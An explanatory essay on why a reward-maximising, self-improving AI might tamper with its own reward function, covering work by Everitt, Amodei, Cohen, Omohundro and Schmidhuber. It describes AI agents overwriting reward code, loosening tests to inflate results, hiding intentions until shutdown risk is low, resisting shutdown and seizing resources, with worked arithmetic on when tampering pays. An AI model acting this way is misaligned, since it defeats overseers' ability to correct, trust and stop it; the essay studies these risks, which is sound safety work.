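# Why a self-improving AGI would have an incentive to tamper with its own reward function, and why sandboxing may not prevent it

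## Rewards, source code and agents that are part of their environment

Reward tampering is interference by an AI system with the process that produces its own reward, a number that its designers have built or trained it to maximize. AI safety researchers discuss the problem mostly in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The problem would be especially serious for an AGI that could also rewrite its own program, because the code that computes its reward is software too. A system that is good at changing software may be able to get more reward by changing that code than by doing any task.

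This section's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle in which, at every time step, an agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or the movement of a motor, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. In RL, the agent also receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has done and observed so far. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total or average reward over time.

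The reward function is the program or procedure that turns information about what happened into the number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a toy world, a grid of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so they choose this rule:

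reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

One diamond and one rock in the goal area give a reward of zero. In a second version of the grid the rule has two settings, d and r, each of which can be +1 or −1:

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend d to be +1 and r to be −1. If both are +1, the same diamond and rock give a reward of 2. This is the observed reward, the number the agent receives. The intended reward, the number it would receive if the reward function measured what the designers want, is still zero. The agent learns only from the observed reward. In this version of the grid, each setting has its own square, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on that square.

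### Where the reward is computed

In textbook accounts of RL, the environment gives the agent a reward alongside each observation. The rule that produces the reward is fixed, so an agent can change how much reward it receives by changing the state of the world, but it cannot change the rule. For much of the field's history, this simplification was harmless. A program playing a video game, for example, can use the joystick to move a character but not to change the score counter directly.

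Even there the simplification can fail. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular series of moves. More generally, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game, "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it there. They conclude that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the thing that computes it.

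In present-day software, the reward function is usually easy to locate. Everitt and colleagues write that it is typically "a computer program running on a nearby computer". If the agent can write files and run commands on that computer, or on another machine in the same network, its actions can affect the program's file and, through it, every reward the agent receives afterwards. The reward function is then part of the environment that the agent can alter, like the settings on the floor of the grid.

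Researchers call an agent in this position an embedded agent. It is physically part of the environment it acts on, so its actions can affect its own workings. Everitt and colleagues count reward tampering among the problems of embedded agency, since people usually think of the reward process as part of the agent. A self-improving system is an extreme case because its reward function, its memory and the code that chooses its actions may all sit in the same directory.

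Amodei and colleagues observe that, for an agent that maximises reward, a bug in the reward function is "simply how the environment works", and exploiting it is a strategy like any other. An action counts as tampering because it violates conditions that the designers took for granted, such as that the agent would leave the source code alone and would not interfere with the people who correct it. Everitt and colleagues build those conditions into their definition of tampering, and point out that without them an observer could not tell from the standard formalism whether tampering had occurred.

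### Four places to tamper

Leike and colleagues name four parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with.

- The feedback. Developers often train a reward function on human judgements instead of writing it by hand, and an agent can corrupt the judgements or the channel that carries them. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one, which installs a reward function that always pays the maximum.
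- The inputs. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.
- The reward code. An agent with permission to edit the scoring program replaces its contents with a single line that returns the highest possible number.
- The stored number. The reward ends up in a memory location, and an agent can write to that location directly. The *Super Mario* bug would in theory let a game-playing agent do this with its score.

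These forms of tampering differ in whether they deprive the agent of information. An agent that blinds its own camera to fool the reward function also loses information it may need later, which gives it some reason to hold back. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the reward function has its own sensors. Editing the code or the stored number doesn't affect the agent's view of the world.

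Tampering differs from what Leike and colleagues call reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering it. In their Atari example, researchers trained a model to predict what human judges would reward, froze it, and then trained a new agent to maximise the predicted reward. The agent's score according to the model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. It had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly, without changing the model. "Reward hacking" covers both gaming and tampering, but the remedies differ. A more accurate reward function cures gaming but does not stop an agent from overwriting that function, which requires protecting the integrity of the hardware, the software and the feedback.

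The distinction between tampering and gaming is less clear for inputs. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming too, since the reward function's code stays intact but rewards the wrong thing. They count it as tampering if the agent changes the relation between the world and the reward function's inputs by more than the designers allowed for. By this test, a robot that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens is tampering, but one that turns its head is not. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes, falls somewhere in between.

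Much of the older literature uses the word "wireheading", which goes back to experiments such as one in 1954, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that switched on the current and forgot to eat and sleep. Authors define the word differently. Everitt and colleagues apply it to tampering with the reward program or its output and treat tampering with feedback separately, while Amodei and colleagues also include an agent that coerces the person who hands out its rewards. Authors also differ on whether it covers an agent rewriting its own code. It is safest to read "wireheading" as an older name for reward tampering in general, and to check what each author means by it.

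### Two forms of self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea that a machine might improve itself to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines. The term "self-improvement" now refers to two quite different things.

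One kind of self-improving agent is a running program that rewrites itself. The classic design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can change any part of its own source code, including its reward function. The agent that makes the edit also collects the reward afterwards, or at least its direct continuation does.

In the other, an AI system does the work of an AI laboratory by writing the training code, practice tasks and tests used to produce the next model. Here one system edits the reward and another receives it, so an AI that loosens its successor's tests gains no reward for itself unless its own reward depends on the successor's results. That dependence is easy to create, because the obvious way to judge an AI engineer is by how well its product scores. The answer to Salvaggio's question, what exactly the "self" in self-improvement refers to, therefore affects whether the AI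 has an incentive to tamper.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the AI company gives each new version of its language model, Claude. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People fix the goal and the checks in advance. If the model could also edit the checks, it could report a much larger speedup from code that trained nothing.

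This second form is well under way. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that in August Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and AI collaborated on over 90% (Dunya News, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its*, 2026). From August to October, a team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how this had affected the pace of progress. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

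The size of the effect is uncertain: estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had said it "may imminently meet".

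People still decide which problems to work on. In one Anthropic project, agents built on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The rubric is what matters for reward tampering, and writing it is one of the last parts of the job that people still do.

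### The argument in five premises

The case that a self-improving AGI would tamper with its reward function rests on five claims.

1. The agent's actions can reach its reward function, or the feedback, inputs or stored number that go with it.
2. The agent can predict what changing them would do to its reward.
3. The agent chooses its actions for the sake of the observed reward it will receive in future.
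4. Tampering brings more observed reward than honest work does, after allowing for the cost and risk of the attempt.
5. The barriers that the designers have put in the way do not hold.

If all five premises are true, tampering is an instrumental goal for the agent, meaning that the agent pursues it because it helps achieve something else. Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it raises the agent's observed reward. Each of the five premises has opponents.

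For a program that can edit all of its own code, premise 1 is true by definition. In 2018, Leike and colleagues were less worried about ordinary systems. They called the existing examples "somewhat contrived" and thought good software design might prevent the problem in practice. Other researchers accept that an agent may be able to alter any running program, and propose agents whose goal is a fact about what the user wants rather than a running program. The agent could learn more about that fact but could not alter it.

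People can foresee how the known exploits would increase reward, and Everitt and colleagues find no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not do the same. Amodei and colleagues raise the idea of training an agent so that it cannot model how its reward is produced. That might suit a cleaning robot, but an AI whose job is to write reward functions could hardly work under such a restriction.

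The deepest disagreement is over premise 3. Some theorists describe a current-goal agent, which scores all possible futures by the goal it has now. Such an agent sees no value in a change that merely makes later rewards larger, because it does not score futures by those rewards. Other critics doubt that training on reward produces a reward seeker at all, since training may shape what a system does without making it pursue reward. The formal results in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* do not address this doubt, because Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises a reward signal an RL agent and leave aside trained models that turn out to have goals of their own.

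Designers can also try to make premise 4 false. It is already false in the trivial case where the reward function gives the maximum reward in every situation, because the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which limits what the agent can gain, or having the original reward function, while it is still in place, give a negative reward to plans that involve replacing it. They concede that a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

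Supporters of sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated computing environment that limits what it can read, change or contact, hold that good engineering can make premise 5 false. Amodei and colleagues list a sandbox among the measures that could help, but warn that engineering will not catch every bug. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", so they look for agents with no incentive to tamper. Greater capability also makes premises 1 and 2 easier to satisfy, but it has no such obvious effect on premise 3, which depends on how people built or trained the agent.

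## Why a reward maximiser would rewrite its reward function

Suppose an agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward it will receive. If it can also rewrite its own goal, no action is worth more to it than installing a goal that every situation satisfies. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a simple mathematical model.

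In the ordinary version of the model, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The record of these exchanges is the agent's history. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. For a reward maximiser, that score is the latest reward. The agent adds up the scores it expects in future, using a discount factor, γ (gamma), to give less weight to distant ones. With γ = 0.9, a score one step away counts for 90% of its value and a score two steps away for 81%.

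### An agent that picks its own next goal

In the self-modifying version, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. To keep its goal, the agent picks the same function again. Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume that the agent can install any function at any moment, that it knows what the edit will do, and that the edit doesn't affect what the environment sends back. They deliberately overestimate the agent's powers because they want designs that stay safe even if an agent had those powers. The overestimate weakens the case that a real system would tamper, since a real system may be unable to make an edit that would benefit it.

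Once the goal can change, "maximise future utility" becomes ambiguous, because either today's function or tomorrow's could score tomorrow's history. A hedonistic agent, in the paper's vocabulary, uses tomorrow's. It values an action like this:

Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ × V(h′) ]

Q is the value of taking action a after history h, E is the expected value, h′ is the history one step later, and V(h′) is the value of everything that follows. The important term is u_next, the utility function that action a installs, because a hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it chose during that step.

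Let u′ be the function that returns 1 for every possible history. Theorem 14 in the paper is that installing u′ at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does in the world.

1. No utility function returns more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ).
2. If the agent always installs u′, then u′ scores every step, and every score is exactly 1 no matter how the environment responds.
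3. The policy is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ), which is the ceiling.

Another policy can at best tie with this one, for instance if doing the task as intended already earned the full score at every step. The definition of Q leaves out how a new goal affects the agent's later choices, but the theorem still holds when this effect is included.

The paper's example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". Suppose that good chess earns an average reward of 0.6 per step and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Playing well is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, while typing the command is worth 1/(1 − 0.9)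 = 10, because the agent afterwards receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it types.

If the search for the bug takes n steps and earns nothing meanwhile, the rewrite is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds the 6 from honest play for up to four steps. With γ = 0.99, honest play is worth 60 and the rewrite 100, so the rewrite is still worth more after a search of 50 steps. An agent that plans further ahead therefore has reason to put more work into tampering.

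Scores between 0 and 1 also limit how much an agent can gain by rewriting its reward function. By contrast, in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, one square of a grid lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle. That number is about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn by following the rules.

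Theorem 14 depends mostly on its definition of a hedonistic agent, which scores the future by the goal it will have then. An agent that scored the future by its current goal would expect the chess command to make it lose more games, and would not type it. So the theorem matters only if a machine built to maximise reward would be hedonistic. Everitt, Filan and colleagues think that agents built to optimise the utility of each moment, as in reinforcement learning, are hedonistic.

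### A reward function on the floor

The gridworld of rocks and diamonds shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The program that computes the reward runs outside the agent, with whatever settings it has at the time, and the agent adds up the results:

total reward = R(S₁, Θ₁) + R(S₂, Θ₂) + R(S₃, Θ₃) + …

Here S is the state of the grid at each step, and Θ (theta) stands for the two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each future reward depends on the settings at that step, as each future score did for the hedonistic chess player.

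Everitt and colleagues start the grid with the wrong settings, so that the reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. When the agent steps on the square that represents the user, both settings change to what the designers intend. The designers assume that the agent will step on this square and avoid the squares that hold the settings.

A standard agent, which maximises the sum above, gets a higher total by breaking these conditions. It makes both settings +1 and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. It needs to flip only the diamond setting if it has avoided the user, and only the rock setting if it has visited the user.

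To find such incentives without solving the whole problem, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The analyst follows the solid arrows forward from an action to a reward. In the gridworld they form two kinds of route:

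- action → state of the grid → reward
- action → settings of the reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state of the grid. But the agent maximises its total reward, and a point adds the same amount to that total however the agent gets it.

A diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the settings to a reward, changing the settings cannot raise the reward, so the agent has no reason to do it. If there is such a chain, the reward may depend on the settings, but the diagram doesn't show the size or direction of the effect. The settings might already be as generous as possible, or the agent might lose more reward by going to change them than it would gain. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.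 Simple arithmetic shows whether tampering increases total reward in the gridworld, but for a real system somebody would have to estimate the gains and losses.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, most obviously when it keeps learning while people use it. Many AI systems instead gather data and learn in separate phases. The researchers expect much of the argument to apply to those systems in some form, but leave the details for later work.

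### Why capability sharpens the incentive

An incentive to rewrite its reward function has no effect on an agent that can neither work out how to do so nor carry it out. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that the reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, though they mentioned a hypothesis that social media algorithms were already changing users' moods to collect more "likes". They also doubted that tampering always requires sophisticated causal reasoning, since agents can often do something competently before they understand it.

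*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that gets reward only by doing what people ask while they watch its training closely. A simple agent in this position learns to associate reward with fulfilling requests. A more knowledgeable agent could work out that all its past successes also involved a high number arriving at a certain place in a computer's memory. It could then infer, without ever having tried it, that writing the number there itself would bring success at every future task, and reward at every time step, even when it has no task to finish.

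The paper compares this to a bear cub that trainers reward with fish. The training works until the cub grows into a grizzly that understands its own strength and can take the fish out of the trainers' hands. To seize its reward in the same way, an AI would need to know a good deal about computing and machine learning. AI companies are trying to give their systems this knowledge so that the systems can do AI research.

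*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls tampering the "uniquely correct" way for the AI to generalise from its training. That is too strong, because the goals "fulfil requests" and "get a high number into memory" fit the training record equally well. Tampering would be uniquely correct only if the AI were already pursuing a high reward number, which many researchers doubt.

Some tampering takes very little intelligence. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents in a grid maze where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned a reward for finishing and a bonus for relieving three built-in needs, such as a need to see something new. These needs could build up over time. Some of the agents also had an action that reset all the needs at once and collected the bonus. Agents learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 training runs with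 that action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, they learned to do so in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

Tampering did not yield more reward than the task. The bonus could not exceed 0.75 over a whole episode, and on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each maze, some route to the goal earned more than that. The best strategies were to press the reset once or twice and then solve the maze, but the learning algorithm failed to find them, and its behaviour stayed close to random. A cap on reward, which Amodei and colleagues proposed as a protection, limited the reward from tampering but did not restore performance on the task. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the first maze again.

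A more capable learner would have tampered less in these mazes, or at least would have also completed the task. Greater capability moves an agent towards whatever yields the most reward, so it makes tampering more likely only where tampering yields more reward than doing the task, as in the chess example and the gridworld.

A self-improving agent may also change its goal by mistake. Many theorists argue that a rational agent would refuse to rewrite its goal because it would foresee how badly the new goal served the old one. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, replies that the agent must then predict the effects of every edit correctly, which no machine with limited resources can do in a chaotic world. Even if it judged 99% of edits correctly, far better than any human could, a superintelligent machine that makes trillions of decisions a second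 would go astray as soon as someone switched it on.

The example exaggerates, because it treats every decision as an edit to the machine's own goal and every mistake as unsafe. A system that makes one edit a day, tests it and keeps a backup has much better odds. Errors still accumulate, however. At 99% accuracy, the chance of making 100 edits without a mistake is about 37%, and for 500 it is below 1%. To have a 99% chance of making a million edits without a mistake, the machine would need an error rate no higher than about one in 100 million.

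Later good decisions might not repair an early bad one either. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. If an edit led the agent to tamper with its reward function, making accurate decisions from then on would help it keep tampering.

### Inert or dangerous

Theorem 14 does not predict what the agent does after tampering, because after the rewrite every action in the world is equally good. An early real example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and that could change its own rules and goals in order to make discoveries. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" the next morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing for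 the rest of the night. On another occasion, one of Eurisko's rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it got credit for almost everything good that happened in the system.

Some people expect an advanced AI to end up idle, as Eurisko did on some nights. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, proposed the "Lebowski theorem", according to which a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward. On this view, reward tampering is a safeguard, because a system would hack its reward and go idle before it became capable enough to threaten anyone. Research that made tampering harder might remove that safeguard.

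Reward tampering would not be a very reliable safeguard, even if it left the system idle. Nobody pays for a machine that does nothing, so developers would switch it off, block the shortcut it had found and try again. They would repeat this until useful work was easier for the system than tampering, with or without help from safety researchers.

An agent that has tampered with its reward function may also resist being switched off, depending on how its new goal treats shutdown. If the goal gives a score of 1 to every history, including those in which the agent no longer runs, the agent loses nothing by being shut down. If reward arrives only while the agent is running, it loses all the reward that would have followed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a benign outcome, in which the agent does not care whether people shut it down, and another in which it becomes a "survival agent", which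 cares only about staying in existence to enjoy its deluded rewards and could be hard to stop. They do not work out which conditions lead to each outcome.

In the chess example, suppose the agent gets reward only while it runs, and that after an open rewrite there is a 5% chance at each step that people notice and switch it off. With γ = 0.9, the value of the rewrite falls from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. This is still more than the 6 from honest play, so the agent tampers at once and people soon catch it. With γ = 0.99, the value falls from 100 to about 17, far below the 60 from honest play. This more patient agent does better to keep playing chess until it can get the risk of shutdown below about 0.7% a step, and then tamper.

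*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that an agent maximising its total reward over all future time would hide its intentions behind good behaviour while it acquired the means to prevent a shutdown. It would also need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, which could lead it to take control of much of the economy. The prospect of tampering later would give it reasons to deceive people and preserve itself now. The scenarios Yampolskiy collects include one in which a machine kills people so that they cannot interfere with its reward, and another in which a machine turns all the matter it can reach into computer memory to store an ever larger reward value.

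A reward maximiser's incentive to edit its reward function does not extend to its forecasts. Sceptics object that the agent could also make its forecasts always predict survival, which is much easier than defending itself against the world. But the agent would judge that edit by its current forecasts, which would predict that the edit does nothing to keep it running. Changing the forecasts would only make the agent worse at predicting its reward, whereas changing the reward function would increase that reward.

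### Six assumptions about an advanced agent

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives the most explicit argument for the dangerous outcome, deriving it from six assumptions. Cohen defended those assumptions against the hosts' objections in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

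The argument starts with a thought experiment that sets aside the problem of describing what people want. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and gives it to the agent as reward. Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's picture. An agent sure of the distal model would try to improve the world.

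The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and making sure nobody interferes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument from the magic box to this result depends on the following assumptions.

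**An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. Cohen accepts the common objection that a system can become very skilled without ever considering where its reward comes from, but only for narrow tasks, not for an agent that must keep learning what success consists of.

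**The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** If it considers one model a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards matter, it has little reason to test them. If both are plausible and it will be acting for years, it has good reason to run a test that sacrifices little reward. Cohen does not think every possible agent would reason this way, because he has designed one that does not, described in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). An ordinary agent benefits from a little experimental tampering because it can change its strategy according to the result. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges the experiment by the least favourable model it takes seriously. In that model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and tampering would not satisfy them. Cohen expects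 normal progress to produce ordinary agents unless developers make a special effort.

**The AI has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.** Cohen gives the counterexample of a program that has only ever played chess. The theory "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one that involves a planet, a computer and a simulated chessboard, so the program would never test the second theory. An AI that works on its own source code is at the other extreme, because it already has to understand the computer that produces its reward.

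One of the hosts suggested training the bias in by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent has to receive that message through some physical signal, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits the evidence. He thought that enough such complications might make an agent dismiss the proximal model, and that people should look into this.

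**The agent can test without losing much reward.** A highly intelligent agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that meets this condition, but a chess program with about 20 legal moves can hardly find one. The assumption also fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because even a short experiment takes up much of the time that matters to it.

**With a rich enough range of actions, some way of securing the reward probably exists.** This assumption extends the problem from tampering to takeover. The hosts challenged it, suggesting to Cohen that an agent could more easily change a line of its own code than take over the world. Cohen agreed, but said the agent would also need to protect the edit, because otherwise people would notice and shut it down the next day, and it would earn very little reward.

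A reward maximiser would keep guarding against threats to its reward even when it was nearly safe. It would build a defence against comets if that raised its chance of full reward over the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, because nothing in its goal penalises effort. A designer could add such a penalty, though Cohen finds it unclear how. The hosts also pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, which Cohen did not dispute.

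**An advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any winnable game.** Here, the agent and people would compete for resources. The agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

The hosts asked whether several powerful AIs might keep one another in check. Cohen thinks that AIs built to guard people would also tamper with their own rewards if they could. A stronger AI could offer them maximum reward for ever in return for staying out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong AIs could work together to secure both their rewards. If designers gave them opposite goals, the balance would last only until one of them gained an advantage, such as people's trust. This reply works only if all the guards are reward maximisers, because a guard with a different kind of goal would have no use for the offer.

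Three of the six assumptions come close to defining an advanced agent: it forms good hypotheses, plans well and beats its opponents. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other three, which concern the agent's initial bias, how much it loses by experimenting and whether it has a way to secure the reward. These vary with the agent's situation, and designers can partly control them through the tasks they set, how far ahead the agent plans and what its actions can affect. Cohen acknowledges that the uncertainty about the future is now in the argument's assumptions. He still considers the outcome likely in practice, because the most valuable work requires agents that pursue long-term goals in the real world, where all six assumptions are most plausible.

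## Why an agent that judges by its present goal would not

A current-goal agent in the chess example would not install "return 1", because the games it then lost would still count as losses by its present goal. Many theorists expect advanced AI systems to work this way, and therefore to guard their goals against change.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, sets out the best-known version of this argument. An edit that helps a system learn faster benefits it for the rest of its existence, but one that subtly alters its goal makes it work against its present goal for just as long. In Omohundro's example, if a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would destroy what it had set out to protect. The agent can foresee this, and its present goal gives it a reason to prevent it. Since later versions of the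 system will edit themselves too, it also has reason to study its own workings and write its goal down explicitly before it changes anything. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro allows for exceptions, in which changing the goal serves the present goal better than keeping it unchanged. A system whose utility function takes up a lot of memory might delete the parts it never expects to use. An agent might also gain from adding a taste for revenge. A threat to retaliate deters others only if they believe it, and retaliating may leave the agent worse off. The agent can make the threat credible by rewriting its goal to value retaliation and showing others the new code. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment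 to promote a marketer's products, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison.

### A machine that must prove each rewrite useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a self-rewriting program that judges every edit by its present goal. The Gödel machine runs two routines side by side. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment as far as the designers know it, and the utility function. That function is typically the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs until it has proved a statement of this form:

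expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. Schmidhuber says it could not install a "bogus" utility function that assigned enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove the switch useful by its present utility function.

The machine can act on the first proof it finds, because a proof of the inequality shows that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. If the machine leaves its code as is, the proof searcher keeps running, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. The value of a rewrite also includes the effects of every later change the rewritten machine will make to itself.

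The drawback is that the machine ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will fail to prove many more. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. But proving that a newly trained neural network is an improvement would require an exact account of what the network will do in the world, which nobody knows how to write.

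### Realistic and ignorant agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems, using the model in which they proved that hedonistic agents rewrite their goals. In this model, an action can install a new utility function or a new policy. A new utility function matters to a current-goal agent only through the behaviour it leads to, so the paper treats both kinds of change as changes of policy.

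Ordinary learning does not count as such a change. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so an agent that behaves differently in response to experience is still following its original policy.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish two current-goal agents by what they expect after an edit. A realistic agent values an action like this:

Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, new policy) ]

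An ignorant agent values it like this:

Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, current policy) ]

In both formulas, u_now is the utility function the agent has when it decides, and V uses the same function to score all later steps. The "new policy" is the one that action a installs. A realistic agent expects to follow its new program after a change, while an ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current program would make every later choice, even if it has installed a different one.

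In the chess example, where honest play is worth 6, suppose the agent makes one more good move, worth 0.6, while installing "return 1". Its successor no longer cares how the games go, and earns only 0.1 a step by the old standard. For a realistic agent, the rewrite is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5

so it declines. An ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after the rewrite, and gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, exactly the value of not making it.

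| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of the rewrite (honest play is worth 6) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either | 10 | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | The goal it has now | Its current policy | 6 | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The goal it has now | The policy it installs | 1.5 | Resists correction |

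Looking further ahead strengthens a hedonistic agent's incentive to tamper, but it increases what a realistic agent would lose by tampering. With γ = 0.99, the realistic agent values the rewrite at 10.5 and honest play at 60.

Theorem 15 generalises the ignorant agent's tie. Two policies that differ only in what they install at one step have the same ignorant value, because the edit affects nothing that the agent takes into account. The agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, but also no reason to avoid it, and could install something disastrous by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. If driving over rocks saved a minute, an ignorant rover would count the minute saved but not the damage to its later decisions. Agents designed on the textbook assumption that actions affect only the environment are typically ignorant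 in this sense.

### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal under its original utility function. The agent may replace this policy, but at every later step its current policy picks an action with exactly the same value under that function as the action the initial policy would have picked.

1. At the start, the agent follows its initial policy, which is optimal by assumption.
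2. Suppose the agent is still choosing optimally at some later step, and is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after at least one possible observation.
3. Compare installing that successor with making the same move and keeping the initial policy. The successor does worse after that observation and no better after any other.
4. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the flawed successor has a lower expected value. An agent that chooses optimally will not install it.
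5. The successor it does install must therefore choose optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

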